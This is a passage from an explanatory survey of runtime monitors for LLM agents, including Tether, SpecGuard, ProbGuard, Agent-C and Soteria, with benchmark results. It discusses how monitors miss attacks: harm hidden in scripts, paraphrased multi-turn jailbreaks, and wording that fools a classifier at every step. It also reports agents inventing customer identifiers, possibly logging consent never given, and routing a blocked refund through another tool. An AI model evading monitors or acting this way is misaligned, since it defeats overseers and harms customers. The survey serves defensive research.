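If the agent displays the inventory, its context is labelled Sensitive. Anything it writes afterwards gets at least that label, since the text might contain details from the inventory. Copying the file without displaying it leaves the context's label unchanged because the file's contents never enter the context.

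### What the proofs cover

In their experiments, Sistla and colleagues used a specification with 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. They proved seven invariants about it, which hold for sequences of abstract actions of any length. They used a language model to find the proofs and Lean to check them.

One invariant is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if it contains none at the start. The proof works like the one for the refund limit. Only two of the 11 actions, reading a file and receiving data from the network, can raise the context's label, and the rules permit each only if the data is at most Sensitive. The maximum of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so no permitted step can raise the context's label to Secret. Other invariants are that Secret data never leaves the local network and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after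 reading untrusted data.

The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover the translation of system calls into those actions. If Tether misses a copy, the new file's label stays too low, and Tether may wrongly allow a later upload. Linux offers many ways to move data between files, and Sistla and colleagues tested the translation on them. They generated sequences of file operations with known labels, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's labels and verdicts with the correct ones. The tests helped them find and fix bugs but can't show that none remain.

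### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the benign runs, the agent only did its assigned task. In the adversarial runs, it also pursued a harmful goal. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in which a language model reviews the agent's commands. They tried it with its default rules, and again with Tether's rules and task settings added to its instructions:

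| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked (of 344) | Benign runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

With Tether's rules, the model-based judge had fewer false alarms overall than Tether, but it missed 37 harmful runs and sometimes permitted requests to sites that the rules did not allow. Neither version of the judge detected harm hidden inside scripts, as one would expect of a judge that can't see a command's effects. With Tether's rules, the judge had more false alarms than Tether on MonitoringBenchHonest, where it blocked 32 of 218 benign runs and Tether blocked 5, but fewer on LinuxArena, where it blocked 23 of 1,372 and Tether blocked 69.

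Faulty tracing caused fewer than half of Tether's 74 false alarms. In 50 runs, Tether flagged the agent for editing a protected system file that the task hadn't mentioned, for instance while installing a package, and in 7 for contacting a site that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues consider it correct to block these actions, and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. A user who just wanted the package installed might disagree about the file edits.

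The other 17 runs, about 1% of all the benign ones, show a basic weakness of system calls as evidence. An agent that searches every file on a computer for a word also opens the secret files. The system calls show that the search program read those files, but not whether anything in them mattered, so Tether has to treat their contents as read.

Even a 4.7% rate can be a burden, because real attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether would block that run along with about 46 harmless ones.

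### How far the results reach

Tether's 100% detection rate applies only to runs it can model. Sistla and colleagues selected replayable runs in which every action ran in the foreground, left a trace and matched one of the 11 abstract actions. They excluded runs with background processes or database queries, and attacks that break no data-flow rule. This selection makes a high score much easier to reach, so the rate is not an estimate of how many attacks Tether would stop in practice.

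Among the runs outside this selection, 28.2% of those from MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those from LinuxArena involved actions that can't be recognised without understanding the content, such as planting a flaw in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The paper gives no counts for these percentages, and the denominator is unclear, though it is probably the remaining runs that could be replayed. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can't follow data through these, but it can detect their use and block it or ask the user. That would also stop many harmless tasks, since ordinary software often uses databases.

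The false-positive rate is probably lower than it would be on new tasks, because the researchers refined the rules on runs from the same benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, the researchers ran them on the recordings and checked the invariants, and they repeated this until the rules no longer blocked too many benign runs. Testing the rules on a different set of tasks would give a better estimate. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues note that practical rules for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

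Someone also has to set the labels. The researchers used each task's description to decide which files were sensitive and which folders and sites the agent could use. They used no information about the harmful goals, so the test was fair. But a company would have to make these decisions for each new kind of task, and a file that nobody marks as sensitive starts out as Public.

The disposable layer protects only the local computer. Once the proxy has forwarded a request, Tether can't take it back, even if the command breaks a rule a moment later. The method wouldn't help with the refund desk's `pay`, because an agent can't try out a bank transfer in a copy of the file system. The current version decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated sites in the experiments, and its tracing program slows commands considerably.

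### The price of overestimating

Belief supports and sensitivity labels both account for possibilities that may turn out to be false. The shield at the refund desk considers all three states although the refund is in only one of them. Tether marks a file as Sensitive if the inventory might have reached it, even if the process that read the inventory wrote something unrelated. If the shield's model contains every real transition and Tether's tracing catches every flow of data, neither permits anything its rules forbid, but both block some harmless actions.

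A new observation can let the shield permit more actions by ruling out states the system might be in. Tether has no equivalent for the agent's context, because the context's label can only rise. If the agent reads the inventory in the morning, it can't send a public message to an outside site in the afternoon, whatever the message contains. Tether doesn't look ahead as a shield does, so it would permit the morning's reading even if the agent had to send such a message to finish its task.

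*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this gradual rise label creep. In its simulations, the size of the system and the way its designers distributed tools among the agents strongly affected how much useful work the labels prevented, but no design avoided the loss entirely. Labeling a model's reply more precisely can limit label creep. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that giving a reply the labels of everything the model has read is sound but may be too conservative. It describes a method that finds the messages that influenced a reply and has the model write the reply again from those alone, so that the new reply needs only their labels.

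The other remedy is declassification, a rule that lowers a label under stated conditions. Tether's language could include such rules, but the benchmark specification didn't use any. The refund desk would need one if the agent had to find out whether customer C17's parcel went to C18's address by mistake. If the agent reads C18's order, its context takes on C18's label, and it can no longer reply to C17. The shop could instead write a small program that compares the two addresses and returns only "yes" or "no", and declassify that answer. But if the agent has already mentioned C18, C17 can infer from a "yes" that C18 received the parcel, so somebody still has to decide when the answer reveals too much to declassify.

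## Conditions that depend on meaning or on predicted risk

Some rules mention facts that even a complete log leaves open. One is the refund desk's rule against refunds to a card that the customer describes as stolen: the log can contain the sentence "my purse vanished on Friday with that card in it" and still have no field called `stolen`. Designers of agents often want conditions of this kind:

- "This message reveals private information" depends on what a reader could infer. "Your sister's parcel will wait until she is out of hospital" contains no address or account number.
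- "The user consented" depends on which question a "yes" answered.
- "This edit is malicious" depends on what the code will do and why the agent wrote it. Deleting a check could be a repair or the start of a break-in.

A language model or a smaller trained classifier can try to answer such questions. Several recent systems use one only to evaluate individual predicates, as *Sapien* can, and leave a monitor to check the order of events.

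### A classifier for the meaning, a monitor for the order

In this hybrid design, the classifier labels each message with the predicates it finds true, and the stolen-card rule becomes:

`always, for every card k: (refund(k) → not once reported_stolen(k))`

The host reads `refund(k)` from the tool call, and the classifier supplies `reported_stolen(k)` from the customer's messages. The monitor records which cards the customer has reported stolen and blocks refunds to them.

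In July 2026, Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled presented TemporalGuard, which applies this design to conversations. According to *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), TemporalGuard treats a conversation as a trace, translates messages into propositions and checks safety rules that refer to earlier points in the conversation. Checking such rules takes little computation, so the translation is the hard part.

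Splitting the work this way improves accuracy. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) compared language models that judged whole logs with TRAC, a system in which a model labels each step and a monitor checks the order of the steps. The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or took temperature readings in simulated worlds. TRAC was the most reliable method, and small models labelling steps did better than large models judging whole logs. A controlled experiment suggests why. Language models reasoned much less accurately about order when events were further apart or there were more constraints, and a labeller that handles one step at a time avoids most of this difficulty.

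The designer still has to choose what the labels mean. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses this choice for attacks that lead a chatbot towards a harmful answer over several innocent-looking messages. A label such as "this conversation is an attack" is already the verdict, so a formula that uses it only repeats the classifier's output. Labels for single words are too narrow, because an attacker can avoid those words by paraphrasing. SpecGuard uses 15 propositions between these extremes, such as "the user establishes a harmful objective" and "the assistant provides procedural detail".

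Its ten rules describe forbidden patterns within one exchange or across two consecutive ones, for example:

`eventually (p and next q)`

Every SpecGuard rule requires evidence that the assistant helped, so a harmful request followed by a refusal raises no alarm. SpecGuard holds each reply back until the monitor has checked it. An alarm identifies the rule, the turns and the text behind each label. Fixed procedures assign the labels without a trained classifier, so the same conversation always gets the same labels, but they can still be wrong.

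### The guarantee that remains

Suppose a run consists of events e₁ to eₙ, and c(e) stands for the labels that the classifier gives event e. A correct monitor for a rule φ then guarantees this:

`verdict = "violated" exactly when every continuation of c(e₁), …, c(eₙ) violates φ`

The monitor's verdict is correct given the classifier's labels, but it is correct about the conversation itself only if the classifier's mistakes don't change the verdict. Proving that the monitor has no errors doesn't make the labels more accurate.

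The effect of a mistake depends on where the predicate stands in the rule. In the stolen-card rule, a missed report lets a refund through, and a false report blocks one. Consent works the other way round:

`always (delete → once consented)`

If the classifier wrongly detects consent, the rule permits a deletion, and if it misses consent, the rule blocks one. A cautious designer would therefore set the classifier to report theft when in doubt, but to report consent only when confident. Mistakes also persist because the conditions use "once". If the classifier mistakes a joke for a report of theft, the card is barred for the rest of the conversation, and a misread "yes" permits every later deletion.

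Classifiers differ widely in how often they make mistakes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested three on conversations written by people. It measured the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would yield 0.5. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695, Qwen3Guard 0.997, and the paper's own classifier, trained only on synthetic conversations, 0.919. The same formula would be nearly useless with Llama Guard 3 but might work well with Qwen3Guard.

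Designers can measure a classifier's errors and build the result into the guarantee. One method, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. Kekatos and colleagues explain in their survey that this assumes new cases are exchangeable with the examples, roughly meaning that both were drawn at random from the same pool. An attacker who tries new wordings until one works breaks that assumption. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2026) instead estimates how stable a model's answers are when the wording, category or spelling of the input changes. A monitor could treat an unstable label as unknown, but a stable label may still be wrong.

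### When the model does more than label

*RvLLM*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes a system that checks a language model's answers against rules from experts. The system interprets the rules in the context of the answer, reasons from them, and asks the model about any new fact it derives. For example, if a model asserts that A is greater than B, a rule could imply that B is not greater than A, and RvLLM would ask whether the model agrees.

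A contradiction shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, provided the rule is right and RvLLM has interpreted the answers correctly. Agreement shows much less, because a model can be consistently wrong. In tests on violations of Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act, comparisons of numbers, and inequalities, RvLLM detected errors by several models. *RvLLM* (2025) acknowledges that its rule language can't express more complex constraints and that its only reasoning method is to apply rules to known facts to derive more facts.

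ShieldAgent relies even more on the learned part. For each proposed action, it retrieves the relevant rules, finds similar checks in its memory, and writes a plan for establishing whether each predicate is true (*ShieldAgent*, 2025). The plan may call tools. Wang and Wei (2025) add in *ProbGuard* that ShieldAgent uses Markov logic networks to weigh the relevance of rules by probability. Its verdict is therefore correct only relative to the plan, the tools' outputs and the weights. Because ShieldAgent keeps adding successful checks to its memory, it may check the same action differently later.

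*ShieldAgent* includes a benchmark of 3,110 cases that records which policies apply to each run. Testers can therefore check whether a guardrail blocked a run for the right reason, which a "safe" or "unsafe" label alone wouldn't show.

### How small error rates add up

A classifier that wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of harmless steps sounds accurate. But agents take many steps, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 50 steps is:

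`1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39`

To bring this down to 1% per run, the classifier could be wrong on only about one step in 5,000.

Real violations are also rare. Let r be the share of runs that are harmful, d the share of harmful runs that raise an alarm, and f the share of harmless runs that do. Then:

`share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)`

Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful and the device catches 95 of them:

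| Harmless runs with an alarm | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (1% per step, 50 steps) | about 39,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Even in the last row, where the classifier errs on only one step in 50,000, about half of the alarms are false. Raising detection to 100% would barely help, since it would add only five real alarms.

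These sums change if the errors are correlated, as they usually are. A customer who writes sarcastically may confuse the classifier in every message, while most customers never confuse it. Suppose 10% of harmless runs have a false-alarm rate of 10% per step and the rest have none. The average is still 1% per step, or half a false alarm per 50-step run, but only about 10% of runs now contain any. Staff would have fewer conversations to review, but the same customers would get blocked repeatedly.

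Correlated errors make a classifier more likely to miss every step of an attack. If an attack takes five steps and the classifier misses each with a probability of 20%, independent errors would let the whole attack through about once in 3,000 attempts. If wording that fools the classifier at one step fools it at all five, the attack succeeds in 20% of attempts. An attacker will look for such wording, so designers shouldn't estimate security by multiplying miss rates. A second classifier trained on similar data may share the first one's blind spots.

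The formula also affects the false-alarm rate. If two labels each have a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and their errors are independent, a rule that fires only when both labels occur together, as SpecGuard's rules do, would have a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. But the errors may not be independent, because a conversation about a dangerous subject can trigger both labels. For example, a nurse's question about overdoses might be labeled as a harmful objective, and the detailed answer might trigger the second label.

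### Predicting a violation

A classifier can also estimate something that hasn't happened yet. Wang, Wei and their co-authors built ProbGuard to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. In their example, a household robot may not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that waits for the tenth minute may act too late, because the robot still has to return to the kitchen.

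ProbGuard works in four steps.

1. Experts choose predicates, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed". Each possible combination is an abstract state.
2. A program counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.
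3. From the chain, a program calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
4. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ.

In the household tests, the estimate in step 2 was:

`P(s → s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k)`

Here n(s, s′) is the number of observed moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of all moves from s, and k is the number of next states that the experts consider possible. Adding 1 prevents the program from treating a move as impossible just because it didn't occur in the recordings.

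Take some invented figures for the stove. From "cooking", the agent turns the stove off and finishes 80% of the time, and leaves the kitchen 20% of the time. From "away", it returns in time 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. The risks of eventually breaking the rule are then:

`risk(cooking) = 0.2 · risk(away)`

`risk(away) = 0.7 · risk(cooking) + 0.3`

The solution gives a risk of about 7% while cooking and 35% while away. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen, because the chance of staying safe would fall from 93% to 65%. With θ = 0.95, it would intervene as soon as the agent started cooking, and with θ = 0.5, it would not intervene until the rule was broken.

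A probabilistic shield calculates risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible from now on, whereas ProbGuard assumes that the agent will behave as it did in the recordings. ProbGuard's assumption suits an agent that nobody can force to take the safest route, but it makes the estimate depend on the agent's usual behavior.

### Household and driving results

The household agent, based on GPT-4o mini, carried out tasks from SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household jobs. Wang and Wei tried two responses to a low probability. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt, so that it could choose a different action:

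| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Per 100 runs, the strictest stopping rule prevented 38 unsafe outcomes but reduced completed tasks by 49. Warnings prevented 27 unsafe outcomes and reduced completed tasks by only 12. They look like the better choice where some violations are tolerable, but the agent could ignore them, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

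In the driving tests, ProbGuard monitored Apollo, a self-driving system made of neural networks and handwritten code, in a simulator. It gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs and gave average lead times of up to 15.84 seconds. The longest average, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also flagged every safe run, so its warnings did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

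Even at θ = 0.3, the warning time was sometimes too short to use. In one red-light scenario it averaged 0.01 seconds, while ProbGuard's calculation alone took about 0.1 seconds. In one collision scenario it was 0.34 seconds. Raising θ to 0.5 lengthened some of these warning times but caused false alarms on 75% of safe runs.

Each Markov chain came from only 30 recorded runs. Estimating the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would have taken between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household models, and between 185 and 1,016 for the driving models. Wang and Wei acknowledge the shortfall and present the tests as evidence of practical usefulness, not as certification. For driving, they also left out the added 1 in the formula because it would have made the required number of runs impractically large, so the driving models treat any move that didn't occur in the recordings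 as impossible.

More recordings would not correct a poor choice of predicates. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove when it has two errands, but no predicate records the number of errands, the chain averages over both situations and underestimates the risk when there are two errands and overestimates it otherwise.

### When the agent changes after training

ProbGuard doesn't update its chain while the agent runs. Suppose the household robot's maker installs a new model that is more easily distracted and returns to the stove in time in only 40% of cases. The true chance of staying safe while away drops from 65% to 35%, but ProbGuard's estimate remains 65%. With θ = 0.6, it doesn't intervene when it should. A change in the environment, such as a longer walk from the front door to the kitchen, could have the same effect.

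The interventions can also make the chain inaccurate. If the chain describes an agent that received no warnings, it may overestimate the risk for an agent that has just received one and usually heeds them.

A fixed rule is less fragile in this respect. "Do not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on" means the same for every agent, and a monitor can detect a violation without knowing the agent's habits. A shop or household that uses forecasts should therefore also keep the fixed rule, record new runs after every model change, and compare observed moves with predicted ones. Wang and Wei list online updates as future work.

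Other predictive guardrails learn how to respond to risks as well as how to predict them. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a guardrail that replaces risky actions with safe ones. In simulated driving and online trading, it steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy. It too depends on how well its training represents the situations it will meet.

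### Whether a hybrid is still formal

Critics can argue that a monitor loses the main benefit of formal methods when its inputs come from a classifier. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that guard models are probabilistic and can't give deterministic guarantees, and that attackers can optimise their text to fool a model that acts as judge. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) similarly objects that testing a medical agent's safeguards on a sample of inputs doesn't guarantee that they work on all inputs. The logic may even do harm by making a guess look proven. In discussing machine translation into logic, the survey by Kekatos and colleagues calls a proof about a mistranslated sentence a "confidently wrong certificate" and considers it worse than no certificate, because people trust it more than a bare prediction. The same danger arises when a monitor evaluates a formula on wrong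 labels.

Purely structural monitors miss many harms, which is the argument for hybrids. The general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested on R-Judge flagged fewer than a quarter of its harmful records, mostly because the harm depended on what the text meant. Sistla and colleagues had to set aside many coding attacks for the same reason. Better logging would not make private information recognisable by its field name.

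Structural checks also raise false alarms. *CaMeLoT* examines an agent's written plan before it runs and can require, for example, that a message's recipient come from a trusted source. If it can't establish a value's origin in advance, it treats the value as untrusted. On harmless tasks from AgentDojo, excluding plans that failed for other reasons, it rejected 24 of 75 plans, and the run-time system CaMeL rejected 26. Both systems tested origin exactly, but users wanted to know whether the message was harmful.

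The critics are right that a hybrid can't guarantee the absence of privacy violations or malicious edits. But a designer can keep the guarantees that don't depend on meaning by letting the classifier only add prohibitions, like the forbid rules that a shop can add to Cedar with Dogwood:

`allow = (structural rules allow) and (classifier raises no objection)`

The refund limit and the payee rule then hold even if an attacker fools the classifier completely. A false alarm can still stop legitimate work, and it could cause the agent to break a rule that requires it to act by a deadline.

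This arrangement doesn't work for consent, because a classifier's "yes" would then give permission for the action. Tying consent to one exact request, as Redpanda's proxy does with approvals, is usually better. If the user confirms a specific deletion with a button, the monitor doesn't need a classifier, although the user may still click without reading.

A monitor has no direct signal that an edit is malicious, since the agent's own statement of its purpose proves nothing. A company can require a person to approve every edit to its login and payment code, which is a structural rule, and use a classifier to flag suspicious edits elsewhere for review. The monitor can then guarantee that no change to the protected files takes effect without approval, but it cannot check whether the reviewer recognises a malicious edit.

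## What happens after an action is blocked

If the refund desk's monitor blocks a refund to the wrong card, the shop avoids a bad payment, but the customer still has a broken kettle and no refund. The agent may then offer the right card, propose the same refund again or give up. The monitor's guarantee doesn't cover what the agent does next or whether the customer gets the refund, so researchers have to measure both by running agents with and without checks.

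### Safe actions, safe runs and safe successes

An action is safe if the rules permit it at that point, and a run is safe if its whole trace obeys the rules. An agent completes a task safely if the run is safe and achieves the goal. An agent that greets the customer and does nothing else produces a safe run but doesn't complete the task.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, turn these distinctions into three rates. Let Rᵢ be 1 if run i achieves its goal and 0 if not, and let Vᵢ be 1 if run i contains at least one violation and 0 if not. Over n runs:

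`success rate = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ`

`safe success rate = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)`

`unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate`

Suppose ten customers ask for refunds that the shop owes them, and the shop tries its agent with and without a monitor:

| | Completed safely | Completed with a violation | Failed safely | Failed with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
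| Monitor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Without the monitor, the success rate is 70%, made up of 40% safe and 30% unsafe successes. In the three unsafe successes, the agent read the order before authenticating the customer. The monitor blocks that read. In one of the three runs, the agent then authenticates the customer and finishes, and in the other two it gets stuck. The success rate falls to 50%, but the safe success rate rises from 40% to 50%.

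Some researchers also report conformance, the share of runs without a violation. Here it rises from 60% to 100%, but a monitor that blocked every tool call would also reach 100%, so conformance means little without a success rate.

In τ-bench and similar benchmarks, a run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. A refund to the wrong card makes the run fail, so a check that blocks it can raise the success rate by giving the agent another chance. Reading an order too early doesn't change the database, and the run can still succeed, so a check that blocks early reading has no such failures to prevent.

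### A verifier that is the same model

Sah and colleagues measured these rates in 2,970 runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They used two small open models in three set-ups. In the simplest, the model calls tools directly. In the other two, the same model also acts as a planner and as a verifier that approves or rejects each action before it runs. Only one of these two verifiers receives the explicit safety rules. The table compares that set-up with direct tool calls:

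| Model and tasks | Success: direct → verifier | Safe success: direct → verifier | Tokens, relative to direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, set-up and domain. It was no higher without a verifier, so the verifier didn't cause the low rates. Adding a verifier also barely changed overall success. Its clearest drawback was the extra computing, since set-ups with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

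Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recover after an intervention, with rates from 21% down to almost zero. These rates count any later success, safe or not, and the zero for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks is based on only three safety rejections. The agents usually failed even without a rejection or a tool error, succeeding in 21.3% of those runs. A rejection by itself made little difference, as 18.7% of runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded.

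The paper is best known for reporting that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. The results section defines this as a share of proposed actions, but the conclusion describes it as a share of runs. If a run contains five forbidden proposals and the verifier has an independent 94% chance of catching each one, it catches all five only 73% of the time.

Neither reading describes strict enforcement of formal rules. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, so it could share the agent's mistakes. Its instructions also required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. The most common violation on retail tasks was using invented identifiers, sometimes in those searches. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the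 test system returned an account. A verifier following those instructions would have approved the search.

If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the host also allowed the third one. An enforcing monitor that did this would lose its guarantee. The host did this in 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and ending those runs instead would have changed each success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

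### Resampling until a call complies

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, replaces the verifier's judgement with a solver and never lets a forbidden call through. If a customer asks the refund desk's agent for a refund to the wrong card, it works like this:

1. The model writes a `refund` call with an order and a card.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules need, such as whether this card paid for this order.
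3. A solver checks whether the trace so far, with this call added, could still be the beginning of a compliant run.
4. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
5. If the allowed number of tries runs out, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that changes nothing and returns an error message with possible reasons. The model can read it and carry on.

With an open model, Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't give it enough access for this, so it prompts their models again for a new call. Rewinding takes less compute and seems to work better. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it raised the score on retail tasks from 36.5% to 42.1%.

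The lookups in step 2 let a rule use facts that never appeared in the conversation. The tools' developers must write a read-only function for each such fact, and Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data between the check and the action. In a real shop, an employee might cancel the order after the check but before the refund.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports the following averages on τ-bench, where "utility" means that the agent completed the task and obeyed the rules:

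| Agent | Conformance: alone → with Agent-C | Utility: alone → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

Agent-C's 100% conformance follows from its design, because it runs no call that breaks its rules. The conformance averages include 34 tests in which the customer tries to make the agent break a rule. On ordinary tasks, the unguarded agents complied in 92% to 93% of retail runs and 70% to 71% of airline runs.

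Utility here is a safe success rate, so it can rise even if the agent completes no more tasks than before. The utility averages don't match the paper's separate results for retail and airline tasks, but those results also show gains, of 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. With Qwen3-32B, the gain on retail tasks was much larger, from 25.5% to 53.3%, and average time per ordinary task rose by 44%.

Two details of the rules weaken the guarantee. The retail policy allows refunds to a gift card the customer already has, but the formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". A stranger's gift card would pass unless the refund tool itself checks the customer's account. The agent also calls a special tool to record that a customer has confirmed an action, so it could record a confirmation the customer never gave.

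### When blocking raises the success rate

Agent-C's figures don't show whether blocking helps agents finish more tasks or only makes the finished ones compliant. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured task completion on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's rules forbid. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

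The researchers added four short checks that read the database before a change and, if the change is forbidden, reject it and give a reason. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment. The checks also made GPT-4o mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

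Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which blocks cancellations that the rules forbid. All 161 of its blocks were correct, but the check on baggage was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. On a small set of retail tasks, where the tools themselves refuse many forbidden changes, similar checks brought no gain.

Sankar and colleagues found no gain either when they tested LEANGUARD live on τ²-bench with five Qwen models. Success was 72.7% without the guardrail and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, but in only 28 of 1,390 runs, so there were few failures to prevent. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs. Many of these, such as attempts to use tools that only the customer has, would have done no damage.

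The largest reported gains come from Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, tested on 207 tasks with four models. It combines an enforcing monitor with a plan that it checks before the agent starts. The table shows the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and a command line:

| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed safely, no guardrail | Completed safely, Soteria | Cost per task |
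|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 → $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 → $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 → $0.43 |

With Soteria, no run contained a violation, so every completed task was also a safe success. The agent completed more airline and retail tasks than it did without Soteria. On Toolathlon, completion fell from 30.2% to 18.6% while safe success rose from 11.6% to 18.6%, the same pattern as in the ten refund runs.

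The size of these gains is less certain than their direction. Each model attempted each task once in the main comparison, and He and colleagues corrected mistaken rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. They also didn't test their monitor without the plan, so the experiment doesn't separate the monitor's effect from the plan's.

### Five responses at the refund desk

These systems differ in what the host does after it blocks a call. The shop could choose among at least five responses. The table applies them to two calls: a $40 refund to card 5520 for an order paid for with card 4401, and a $6 payment to account 9052 before an employee has approved it.

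| Response | Refund to the wrong card | Payment to an unapproved account |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | The customer gets neither a refund nor an explanation. | The customer gets the refund but not the postage. |
| Refuse with a reason | The agent learns that only card 4401 is allowed and can offer it. | The agent learns that an approval is missing and can request one. |
| Substitute another action | The host refunds card 4401, which the customer may not want. | There is no good substitute, because the money is for the customer's sister. |
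| Ask a person | An employee explains the rule or makes an exception, if the shop allows any. | An employee approves or rejects the account, as the rule requires. |
| Replan | The agent offers card 4401 and has a next step ready if that account is closed. | The agent gets the approval first and then pays. |

Halting is the simplest response and does not depend on what the model does next. It makes sense if the shop suspects that an attacker controls the agent, but it is a poor response to a mistake that the agent could correct in its next message.

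Sankar and colleagues compared bare denials with denials that name the broken rule and suggest how to comply with it. The explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall success was 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explanations, a difference that could again be due to chance.

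Many of the denied actions should never happen, so a recovery rate as low as 9.1% isn't necessarily bad. If the rules forbid a cancellation outright, the agent should explain this and stop trying. Some agents keep trying, as GPT-4o mini did in one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, where it repeatedly ran into the same check and failed all five attempts. Telling an agent why an action was denied can also steer it towards a gap in the rules. If the refund desk's agent learns that it can't refund card 5520, it may try to send the $40 with `pay` instead.

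Substitution avoids this back-and-forth. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a denied call and proves that the policy permits the result. They applied it to 252 recorded denials that changing the arguments might have fixed, and it found a permitted version for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those 88 cases, the change was to refund the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so their effect on live runs is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those runs succeeded.

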